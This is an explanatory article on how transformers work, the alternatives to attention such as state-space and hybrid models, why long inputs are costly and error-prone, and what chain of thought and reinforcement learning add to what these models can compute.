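# Are transformers being replaced? Alternatives to attention for reasoning and long inputs

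## How a transformer works and what replacing it would mean

A transformer is a neural network that uses an operation called attention to pass information between the words of a text. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. It is now the standard design for large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The basic design has changed little. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Sebastian Raschka compares GPT-2 from 2019 with models from 2024 and 2025 and notes how similar their structure still is. In *microgpt*, Andrej Karpathy fits a complete small transformer, including its training code, into 200 lines of Python, and he considers everything beyond that a matter of efficiency.

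Researchers have proposed many alternatives to the transformer, mainly because the computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length. Whether an alternative counts as a replacement depends on which part of the network it changes, so this section describes the parts first.

### One token's path through the network

Suppose the input is *The keys are in the drawer, so Maria opened the*, and the network has to supply the next word. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. In the 2017 model, each list had 512 numbers. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the network also needs a signal for position. Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each embedding, while newer models mostly encode position by rotating vectors.

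Now follow the last token, *the*. In each layer the network multiplies its vector by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value, and it does the same for every other token. The query works like a search term and the key like the label on a file, with the value as the file's contents. Stacking these vectors as rows, one row per token, gives three matrices Q, K and V, and attention is the formula

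Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Kᵀ is the matrix K with its rows turned into columns. For a text of n tokens, QKᵀ is a table of n rows and n columns. The entry in row i and column j is the dot product of token i's query and token j's key, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A large dot product means a good match. The symbol d is the number of entries in a key, which was 64 in the 2017 model. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total for its row, which gives positive weights that sum to 1 across the row. Multiplying by V then gives each token a weighted average of the values.

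Suppose the scaled scores of *the* against *drawer*, *keys* and *Maria* are 2, 1 and 0, and ignore the other tokens. Softmax turns them into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so about two thirds of what *the* receives comes from *drawer*. Dividing by √d helps keep such blends possible. If the entries of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and its typical size grows as √d. Without the division by √64 = 8, the scores in the example would be 16, 8 and 0, and *drawer* would get 99.97% of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this far apart make softmax's gradients (the values used to adjust the model's parameters in training) too small to be useful.

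A network that learns to predict the next word must not have access to that word. The software therefore sets the scores for all later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. This form of full attention, the one language models use, compares each token with every earlier one. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The 2017 model used eight per layer, because a single head would have to average together everything a token needs from different places.

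The feed-forward layer comes after attention and processes each token separately. In the 2017 model, it multiplies the token's vector by a matrix that widens it from 512 entries to 2,048, sets the negative entries to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that brings it back to 512. In a standard language model, only attention moves information between tokens, which is why most of the debate over replacing the transformer is about attention.

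Attention and the feed-forward layer each add their output to the vector they receive instead of overwriting it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The vector for *the* starts as the word's embedding and accumulates what each layer computes about its context. A transformer block, which many papers call a layer, consists of one attention step and one feed-forward step, plus normalisation to keep the numbers in range. Language models stack dozens of these blocks.

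After the last layer, the network multiplies the last token's final vector by one more matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Drawer* should get a high probability. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

Much of that repeated work can be avoided. Since no token attends to later ones, the keys and values of the existing text stay the same when a new token arrives, so the software stores them in a "KV cache". For each new token, it computes only one query, key and value per head, and compares the query with all the stored keys. The cache grows with every token, and for long texts it becomes one of the main costs of running a model.

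### Changes that leave attention alone

Some large changes to the transformer since 2017 don't involve attention. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many parallel ones, called experts, and adds a small router that sends each token to a few of them. The model can then hold far more weights than it uses on any one token. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* describes Olala v1.0 Mini, a small model from November 2026 that has 6.8 billion weights and uses about 1 billion per token. All 36 of its layers have experts, but only 7 use attention. The other 29 use Mamba, a recurrent design. Developers can evidently decide whether a layer uses experts independently of whether it uses attention.

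Training is also a separate matter. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model makes several attempts at a task, a checker scores them, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers build reasoning models largely this way, using tasks such as mathematics and code where a program can verify the answer. These models write out a long chain of thought before they reply.

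Neither procedure requires attention, so a jump in ability from one model to the next is weak evidence about architecture. For example, Raschka thinks it highly likely that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, departs from the usual layout, but he attributes its performance mainly to better training recipes and data.

### What the transformer itself replaced

Before 2017, the usual network for text was the recurrent neural network, which reads tokens in order and carries a hidden state, a vector of fixed size, from each token to the next. The state is updated by hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ is the embedding of token t, hₜ is the state after reading it, and f is a learned function that stays the same at every step. *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025), a survey of alternatives to the transformer, lists three weaknesses of these networks. The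 training signal tends to shrink or explode as it passes back through many steps. The state's fixed size limits how much it can hold, however long the text is. Training is also hard to spread over parallel hardware.

Researchers first added attention to recurrent networks so that the networks could reach back to earlier words directly instead of forgetting them. In 2017, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts, Vaswani and colleagues dropped the recurrent part and kept only the attention. The motive they put first was parallel training. A recurrent network must compute h₁ before h₂ and h₂ before h₃, so a chip that can do thousands of multiplications at once sits idle much of the time. During training, a transformer can process all positions of a layer at once because the whole text is already available.

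"Attention Is All You Need" also compares the number of operations in each kind of layer. With n tokens and vectors of d entries, an attention layer needs on the order of n²d operations and a recurrent layer nd², so attention takes roughly n/d times as much work. With d = 512, that is about a tenth as much for a sentence of 50 tokens and roughly 200 times as much for a text of 100,000 tokens. The inputs in 2017 were sentences, so attention needed much less work. The larger of the paper's two main models scored 28.4 on a standard English–German translation test, more than two points above the best earlier systems, after training for three and a half days on eight graphics processors. By the paper's estimate, this took about an eighth of the computation used to train Google's best recurrent system.

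Transformers have this advantage in parallelism only during training. When generating text, a transformer produces one token at a time, as a recurrent network does, and must also maintain a growing cache. Newer recurrent layers, which Fichtl and colleagues survey, have mathematical forms that allow parallel training. This removes much of the original case against recurrence, though the fixed-size state remains a drawback.

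### Four parts a designer can replace

Most proposals change how tokens exchange information by replacing attention with a recurrent layer and leaving the rest of the block as it is. These layers include state-space models such as Mamba, which derive from the equations of linear dynamical systems, and linear attention, which stores key–value pairs in a single fixed-size matrix. Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* examines Qwen3-Next, a 2025 model from Alibaba in which three of every four blocks use a recurrent layer of the linear-attention type and the fourth uses full attention. Every block has a mixture of experts in its feed-forward slot.

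A designer can instead keep attention and run the layers more than once, as looped models do. Nanbeige4.2-3B, one of Raschka's examples, passes its input through 22 blocks and then passes the result through the same blocks again, which gives it the depth of 44 blocks with the weights of 22. This is a kind of recurrence, but it runs through the network's depth rather than along the text, and tokens still exchange information by attention. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that OpenAI had looped part of Astra. OpenAI researchers responded that they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible.

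The order in which a model generates text can also change. A diffusion language model starts from a row of masked positions and fills in many of them at once over several passes, so a 2,000-token answer might take 64 passes instead of 2,000. The model can still be a transformer. LLaDA, a well-known example, uses the architecture of Meta's Llama 3 without the mask that hides later tokens, and is trained to restore masked words.

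An ordinary model's weights stay frozen after training, so only its cache changes when it reads a document. Test-time training also updates some of the weights as the model reads. Titans, a Google design, combines attention with a memory module that stores surprising parts of the input in its own weights.

### When a model stops being a transformer

There is no agreed line between transformers and other models. Vaswani and colleagues defined their model as one based solely on attention, with no recurrence, and by that standard Qwen3-Next is not a transformer. Few people are that strict. Raschka regards Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, a similar model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as transformers with state-space components, and IBM's Granite 4.0 and Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 2 as state-space models with transformer components. He concedes that one could argue for a single category. Nathan Lambert,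 in Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, calls this kind of mixture a hybrid. He later guesses there is about an even chance that one of the three leading closed models is "an RNN", by which he seems to mean a hybrid.

The researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a wager on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still lead on most language benchmarks on January 1, 2027. The outcome could depend on how that term is defined, but the proposition, as Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* reproduces it, does not specify how much recurrence such a model may contain.

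The mathematics does not settle the matter either. State-space models do not compute attention weights directly, but *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), another survey, points to a formal result from 2024 that connects them to attention. For certain state-space models, the same calculation can run either as a step-by-step update of a memory or as a table of comparisons between tokens.

Still, ordinary usage suggests that a model counts as a transformer if its tokens exchange information through attention. People call looped models transformers, and they describe LLaDA as a transformer with a different training objective. Hardly anyone calls Mamba one, although it also has embeddings, residual connections and next-token prediction. Changing the number of passes a model makes, the order in which it generates text or which of its weights are frozen does not by itself stop it from being a transformer.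 Because a model can also keep attention in part, the claim that newer designs have superseded attention can mean three things.

| Sense of "superseded" | What the layers do | Example | Memory as the text grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention removed | Recurrent layers carry all information between tokens | Mamba | Constant |
| Attention kept in a minority of layers | Most layers are recurrent, the rest use attention | Qwen3-Next, with full attention in 12 of 48 layers | Grows in the attention layers only |
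| Attention kept but approximated | Layers still use attention, but many compare each token with only a subset of earlier ones, or with a compressed version of them | DeepSeek V3.2 | Usually still grows, though each token needs fewer comparisons |

Kimi Linear uses full attention in one of every four layers, so its KV cache is 75% smaller than that of a comparable model with full attention in every layer. The remaining quarter of the cache still grows with every token, which would not happen in a model with no attention.

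The labels in the literature do not exactly match these three senses. Linear attention began as an approximation to attention but works as a fixed-size memory, so a model built only from such layers belongs in the first row. In their survey, Fichtl and colleagues use "hybrid" for models that alternate full attention with sparse attention, which covers a chosen subset of earlier tokens. Those models belong in the third row because they contain no recurrent layers. Fichtl and colleagues expect no model without full attention at the frontier for the foreseeable future, and see hybrids "catching up fast". Their forecast counts against the first sense of "superseded" but could support either of the other two, because they use "hybrid" so broadly.

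## Why long inputs are expensive and error-prone for attention

Simple arithmetic gives the amount of computation and KV cache memory that attention needs for long inputs. Accuracy also tends to fall as inputs get longer, even in models with a context window (the largest number of tokens they can take in at once) of a million tokens. Only some of the causes of this loss lie in attention.

### Computation and memory

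In a model whose vectors have d entries, attention in each layer compares the token at position n with about n keys. Across all heads, a query and a key have d entries each, so one comparison takes d multiplications and about d additions. Comparing the token with all n keys therefore takes about 2dn operations. The weighted average of the n values takes another 2dn, for a total of about 4dn per layer.

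Applying the layer's weights takes the same amount of computation at every position. Attention has four d × d matrices, three that produce the queries, keys and values and one that recombines the heads' outputs. The two feed-forward matrices have 4d² entries each, which brings the total to 12d² weights. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so applying them all takes 24d² operations per position. Attending to n tokens takes 4nd operations, which equals 24d² when n = 6d. For d = 8,192, a plausible size for a large model, this happens at about 49,000 tokens.

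At the thousandth token, the comparisons add only 2% to the computation done with the weights, but at the millionth they take 20 times as much computation as the weights. The average token has half the input before it, so over a whole million-token input the comparisons take about 10 times as much computation as the weights. Going from 100,000 tokens to a million multiplies the total computation by about 55.

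Long inputs also take up a lot of memory, because the model caches keys and values for every token. Suppose a model has 60 layers, each with 8 key–value heads of 128 dimensions, and stores every number in 2 bytes. Each token takes up 60 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 245,760 bytes, or about 246 kB (one factor of 2 is for the key and the value, the other for the bytes). A million tokens take up about 246 GB, roughly three times the memory of an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. The cache would be even larger if several query heads didn't share each key–value head. If each of 64 query heads had its own, the cache would need about 2 TB.

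To generate each new token, the hardware has to read the whole cache. At 10 TB per second, that takes about 25 milliseconds per token before any other work. A server can read the model's weights once for many users by handling their requests together, but it has to read each conversation's cache separately. Reading a prompt is easier to speed up because the chips can process all its tokens in parallel. This is why attention often takes much longer during generation than during the initial reading, as Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard*.

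Some AI companies pass part of this cost on to customers. In March 2026, the software developer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI charged more for GPT-5.4 prompts above 272,000 tokens, and Google charged more for Gemini 3.1 Pro prompts above 200,000. Anthropic had no such surcharge on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, though that may reflect its pricing strategy as much as its costs.

### Limits on faster attention

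The output of attention has only n × d numbers, so an algorithm might be able to compute it without making all n² comparisons. *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) gives a condition under which this is possible, and evidence that it is impossible otherwise.

The fast algorithm needs small scores because it replaces the exponential eˣ with a short polynomial, such as 1 + x + x²/2, that is close to it when x is small. The n × n table then becomes the product of two thin matrices, U₁U₂ᵀ. The software can multiply U₂ᵀ by V first and never build the table, so the running time grows almost in proportion to n. This requires the entries of the queries and keys to stay well below √(log n). *Support Basis*, by Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues, showed that the entries are rarely this small in practice.

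For entries that large, Alman and Song prove a lower bound by relating attention to the problem of finding the closest pair of points between two sets of n points, with one point from each set. Checking every pair takes about n² steps. If one set serves as the queries and the other as the keys, the closest pairs produce the largest scores, so a fast algorithm for attention would, after some adjustments, also find close pairs fast. Earlier work had shown that if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no algorithm can find even an approximately closest pair in n^(2−q) steps, for any q above 0.

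That hypothesis is about logic puzzles in which m true-or-false variables have to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most k of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2ᵐ steps, and the hypothesis is that, as k grows, no method does substantially better. It is a popular but unproved conjecture, stronger than P ≠ NP.

The 2023 bound leaves a large gap because it rules out only extremely accurate approximations, with an error of at most n^(−C) for some constant C. Haverbeck and colleagues point out that it would still allow a linear-time algorithm with an error of n^(−100), whose output would in practice be indistinguishable from the exact result. They close the gap by showing that, under the same hypothesis, no algorithm that runs in n^(2−q) steps can guarantee an error below 1/2 on every input when all values lie between 0 and 1. An algorithm that always returns 1/2 already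 guarantees an error of at most 1/2. Preparing the KV cache in advance doesn't help. Even if one key gets most of the weight, no method can always find it in much less time than it takes to check every key.

These theorems concern the worst possible input, and an algorithm that fails on it may still do well on novels, contracts and source code. Haverbeck and colleagues make the same point, and conclude that a fast approximation has to exploit some structure in its inputs. Designers who rely on such structure get good average results but no guarantee for unusual text. The theorems also limit only how fast computation grows with input length, so they don't rule out a method that computes attention with a tenth of the computation at every length.

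They also don't cover layers that compute something other than attention. However, Fichtl and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Alman and Yu that, under the same hypothesis, certain document-similarity tasks require quadratic time with any architecture.

### Why accuracy falls with length

Softmax weights always sum to 1, so every additional token takes some weight from the others. Suppose the one relevant token scores 10 for a query and every other token scores 0. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, the relevant token gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 others, 18% among 100,000 and 2% among a million. Its score would have to rise to about 17 to get 96% among a million. The lead it needs grows only with the logarithm of the length, and training can produce scores that large, so dilution makes long inputs harder to handle but not impossible.

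The same logarithm appears in Alman and Song's threshold. In their scaling, entries of size √(log n) allow scores of about log n, which is the score one key needs to match the combined weight of n others. Attention therefore becomes hard to speed up at roughly the point where it can pick out a single token from the whole text.

Real documents are harder than this example because many irrelevant tokens score well above 0. A long contract might contain forty termination dates that differ only in the party they apply to. Longer texts usually have more of these near-matches.

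Models can also make errors when two tokens are farther apart than any in the training texts. Most newer models mark position by rotating pairs of entries in each query and key, some quickly and others slowly, so that the attention score depends on the distance between two tokens. Suppose one pair makes a full turn every 50,000 tokens and the training texts are 8,000 tokens long. Training then covers only angles up to 58 degrees, while two tokens 40,000 apart produce an angle of 288 degrees. Fichtl and colleagues count this among the basic limits of transformers. They add that models without explicit position signals handle somewhat longer texts but still have a limit.

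Finding one fact is also easier than combining several. A model that finds each fact with 95% probability, independently of the others, would find all eight facts in a set only 66% of the time, and it would still have to reason about them. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy dropped sharply on questions that needed several linked facts, while retrieval of single facts stayed reliable.

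Task difficulty can't fully explain why models make errors on long inputs, though. Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, on inputs of different lengths. The models became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks such as reproducing a run of repeated words.

### How the tests work

In the simplest common test, needle in a haystack, one sentence is placed in a long, unrelated text and the model has to retrieve it. The question usually shares words with the sentence, so the model can often find it by matching words. Chroma notes that near-perfect scores on this test have led people to assume that models handle long inputs equally well on other tasks.

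RULER, which Nvidia researchers released in 2024, generates harder tasks at any chosen length. In one, the text contains *X1 = 4827* near the beginning, *X2 = X1* thousands of tokens later and *X3 = X2* further on, and the model has to list every variable equal to 4827. Other tasks use several similar needles, have the model find the most frequent words in a long list, or hide the paragraph that answers an ordinary question among irrelevant ones.

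NoLiMa, from 2025, removes most of the overlap in wording between the question and the sentence that answers it. For example, the text might include the sentence *Omar's flat looks out on the Sagrada Família*, and the model has to say which character has been to Barcelona. The question and the sentence share no words, so the model has to know from training that the church is in Barcelona.

LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* describes multi-round coreference resolution (MRCR), a task in which the input is a long synthetic conversation with repeated requests. In the 8-needle version, for example, the user might ask for a poem about lighthouses eight times among hundreds of other requests, then ask for the fifth of those poems again. All eight poems match the request about equally well, so the model also has to work out which came fifth.

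GraphWalks fills the input with a list of links between points in a network. An easier task is to name every point that links directly to a given point, while a harder one is to run a breadth-first search, which follows links outward from a starting point for a set number of steps.

These inputs are artificial. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports a test on document collections of 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. Some questions require the model to combine information across documents, such as how many of the people described joined a company before 2020. Others are about people or things that don't appear in the documents, and the correct response is to say so.

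Anthropic now tests long-context performance with a programming task, ProgramBench, the only benchmark in the long-context section of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. The model gets a compiled program, such as the database SQLite, and its documentation, and has to write source code that behaves the same way. Hidden tests check the result. The work can fill the full million-token context window.

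### Scores

In 2025, GPT-5 led the 2-needle version of MRCR at 128,000 tokens with 95.2%, according to LLM Stats. The 8-needle version near a million tokens was much harder. *Long Context Benchmarks*, an article from March 2026, listed scores between 24.5% and 76% for three models that accepted a million tokens. Later figures come from the vendor blog CodingFleet and from OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

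| Model | Input length (tokens) | MRCR v2, 8 needles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 million | 32.2% | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.5 | 512,000 to 1 million | 74.0% | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% | OpenAI |
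| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% | OpenAI |

On inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5%. These are OpenAI's best results at any level of reasoning effort. This kind of retrieval is close to solved.

Scores from different laboratories are not always comparable. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) found that developers had used different versions of the needle tests and MRCR, and that Google's results for Gemini 2.0 came from an internal version. Google DeepMind still has its own variant, so scores from it cannot be added to the table above. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.0% on this variant at 128,000 tokens, compared with 93.5% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 81.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.

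Tests that require more than retrieval show larger losses. According to Agentpedia, which relays Anthropic's figures from June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 at a million tokens on the GraphWalks task of finding direct links. On breadth-first search, its score fell nearly 12 points, from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million. The 18-point gap between the two tasks at a million tokens can't come from length, since the length is the same.

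*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) supports the same conclusion with synthetic tasks 128,000 tokens long. Leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, did well on several of the basic versions, but every model's performance collapsed as the tasks became more difficult.

In the document test, the accuracy of 11 models fell by an average of 23.9 percentage points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, and it fell fastest on questions that required combining information. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.6, an open-weight Chinese model, invented answers to nearly three quarters of the questions about things that weren't in the documents. A good result at one length is evidently a poor guide to results at the next, since GLM 4.6's successor, GLM 4.7, had lost only 3 points at 128,000 tokens but 29 at 200,000.

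Agents, which act through tools over many steps, have the same trouble. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), most models completed more than 70% of tasks when the description of their environment took up 8,000 tokens. From about 32,000 tokens, the gap between the leading closed models and the open ones widened, and at greater lengths the closed models were two to three times as accurate. On ProgramBench, Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests and Opus 5 passed 85.4%. Anthropic considers the benchmark a strong measure of long-context coding, but a single score can't separate the effect of length from that of programming skill.

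Much shorter inputs still cause errors in recent models. *General Decision Models* (October 2026) compares DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 with Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers. All three were less accurate on longer inputs. Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000. All three were also least accurate when the relevant sentence was near the middle of the input, a pattern researchers had reported for earlier models.

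### Which failures come from attention

The computation and memory that long inputs require come from attention itself, so training can't reduce the number of comparisons in full attention or the size of its cache. Developers can cut both without replacing attention. Dilution is also built in, because it comes from softmax, but training can offset it.

Retrieval failures seem to depend heavily on training. OpenAI's score on the hardest range of MRCR rose from 36.6% with GPT-5.4 to 96.3% with Astra in six months. If Astra still uses attention, as seems likely, most of GPT-5.4's errors on that test weren't inherent to attention. Claude's score fell from 76% with Opus 4.6 to 32.2% with Opus 4.7, which CodingFleet attributes to a deliberate trade-off in favour of honesty. A change that large between consecutive versions looks more like a result of training than a limit of the architecture, though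 neither company has published enough detail to confirm this.

The problem with unfamiliar positions comes from both the model's design and its training. The rotation scheme produces new angles at those positions, and they remain unfamiliar because the training data has too few long texts. Models' weaker use of information in the middle of a text probably has mixed causes too. The beginning has an advantage because every later token can attend to the first few tokens and pass on what they contain. The end benefits because the most recent words in ordinary writing are usually the best guide to the next one, and pretraining rewards a model for relying on them.

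Models invent answers mainly because of their training, since a model can learn to say that something is missing. Attention may contribute a little, because a head returns some mixture of values even when nothing in the text matches the query. The model has to learn to recognise when that mixture contains no relevant information.

Difficulty combining facts is the problem least specific to long inputs. *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn new material from the prompt and apply it. Every model did worse as the material grew longer, regardless of reasoning effort. Higher effort helped a larger number of models at longer lengths, but the best model, GPT-5.1, still solved only 16.2% of the tasks above 32,000 tokens. A replacement for attention that only reduced the computation needed for long inputs would not solve this problem.

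## What a transformer can compute step by step, and how reasoning models changed it

Combining facts usually takes several steps, and a later step may need the result of an earlier one. A transformer can perform only a fixed number of these dependent steps each time it runs, which limits a model that has to answer at once. A model can get past this limit by writing out its work first, and reinforcement learning has made models far better at doing so.

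### The depth of one pass

Suppose a model has 60 blocks. To produce a token, it runs the text through all 60 in order, and each block can build on the results of earlier ones. The model therefore does 60 steps of work per token, whether it is adding 2 + 3 or working out who wins a chess endgame. A longer question adds more tokens for the model to process in parallel, but it doesn't add more steps.

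This becomes a problem when a transformer has to track shuffled cups. Suppose five cups stand in a row with a different object under each, and someone swaps two cups at a time. The task is to work out where each object ends up. The obvious method updates the arrangement after every swap, so 1,000 swaps take 1,000 consecutive steps. A faster method merges each pair of neighbouring swaps into one rearrangement, then keeps merging neighbouring pairs until only one rearrangement is left. All the merges in a round can happen at once, so 1,000 swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, while the number of blocks stays the same.

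### The circuit class TC⁰

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a formal version of this by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates without loops, in which each gate takes in 0s and 1s and outputs a single 0 or 1. The gates here are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of these gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. The number of gates may grow with the input's length n, but only polynomially (like n² or n³, but not 2ⁿ). A simple procedure must also be able to generate the circuit for each length, so that nobody can hide answers in it.

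TC⁰ includes problems such as multiplying long numbers and sorting long lists. Transformers fall within it because they have a fixed number of blocks, and each block mostly adds, multiplies and averages. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe the usual proof, which replaces each operation in a block with a small circuit and then joins the circuits together. Majority gates handle the averages that attention takes over n tokens. Each block becomes a fixed number of gate layers, so the whole network does too.

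Tracking five shuffled cups is probably beyond TC⁰, though tracking four is not. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking five shuffled objects is as hard as any problem in the class NC¹, whose circuits may get deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. Most theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems that TC⁰ does not. If they are right, no transformer that answers at once can track five cups through lists of every length. Under similar conjectures, Merrill and Sabharwal add systems of linear equations and several kinds of logic and planning problems to the list of what such transformers cannot solve in general.

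The theorem assumes that the length in bits of each number inside the network is proportional to log n, which is roughly the length needed to point to any position in the text. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20. The assumption is generous, since real models store numbers in a fixed length, often 16 bits. Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice. The conjectures are a weaker point, because according to Kolaitis and Sengupta, nobody has ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time.

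The theorem also concerns perfect answers on arbitrarily long inputs, so it is a poor guide to how many swaps a particular model can handle. If one round of merging took two or three blocks, a model with 60 blocks could in principle track a million swaps in a single pass. Trained models fall far short of that. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on a task much like the cups. When the models had to answer immediately, they mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing a number between 1 and 5.

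Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that the limit comes from parallelism. Transformers train quickly because they do many computations at once in a few rounds, but this limits how many steps can each depend on the one before. Merrill and Sabharwal expect any equally parallel design to have similar limits, which would include many of the recurrent layers now competing with attention.

### What written steps add

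The theorem does not cover a model that reads its own output before it answers. In a chain of thought, each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next pass. In the cup example, the model can write down the arrangement after each swap. To write the next arrangement, it needs only the latest one and the next swap. Attention can find both, and each update takes the same small amount of work. A thousand tokens allow a thousand sequential passes through the 60 blocks, for up to 60,000 dependent rounds.

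Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that the computational power a transformer gains from chain of thought depends on how many intermediate tokens it writes.

| Written tokens for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can then solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| About log n | Little or nothing more than without them | None known |
| In proportion to n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one reading of the input | Five shuffled cups |
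| In proportion to n² | Many problems that an ordinary computer solves in about n steps | Whether one-way links lead from one point in a network to another |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time | Systems of linear equations |

The proof uses the tokens in the chain of thought to imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each token records one step of the machine: the symbol it wrote, the direction it moved and its new state. The transformer adds up the past moves to get the machine's current position, then uses attention to find the last step at which the machine was there and read the symbol it wrote. A model without attention would have to store the tape in some other way, which is difficult if its memory has a fixed size.

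This construction relies on an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified normalisation step. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that ordinary softmax attention can also simulate any Turing machine if the chain has no length limit. The bigger obstacle is how much compute and memory the chain would need. For an input of 100,000 tokens, n² is 10 billion tokens, and each would add to the KV cache.

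### Training on answers that a program can check

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Pretraining gives a model limited practice at written reasoning, because people usually publish the finished argument without the false starts. Paying people to write out good reasoning is expensive. Reinforcement learning gets around the shortage because it needs only problems and a way to check the answers.

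Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem, and a program finds that two of the final answers are right. Right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average is 0.25. One common training method compares each solution's score with this average. It makes the tokens of the two right solutions more probable, with a weight of 0.75, and the tokens of the six wrong ones less probable, with a weight of 0.25. Nobody grades the intermediate steps, but if working in small steps or rechecking a result leads to right answers more often, the model learns to do more of it. If all eight solutions are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing, so developers need problems that the model solves sometimes but not always.

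The Chinese company DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Its counterpart V3 doesn't have this training. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to add up the numbers for a series of those words. V3, answering without written reasoning, failed with as few as four words. R1 could handle more than 100, and GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. Adding up a list of numbers is within TC⁰, so the theorem doesn't explain V3's failure. V3's architecture probably allows it to do this in one pass, but it hadn't learned how.

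The hybrid model Qwen3-Next did better on this test than some larger models that use only attention. Sinha and colleagues take this as a hint that architecture matters, though the models also differ in training.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. One test is to give a model many attempts at a problem and see whether any of them succeeds. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to pairs of models, one with reasoning training and one without, and gave both the same total number of tokens. On an older set of mathematics problems, the two did about equally well, which suggests that the ability was already there before reasoning training. On newer competition problems and medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Some of the difference between the older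 and newer problem sets may be due to older problems having leaked into the training data.

### Do small errors doom long answers?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known mathematical argument against autoregressive language models. In slides for a Harvard talk, LeCun (2024) assumed that each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.001 and n = 5,000, that probability is about 0.7%. LeCun concluded that such models are "doomed" without a major redesign. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated this in September 2025.

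The argument applies to any model that writes one token after another, including recurrent models such as Mamba as well as transformers. Even if it is right, it gives no reason to replace attention.

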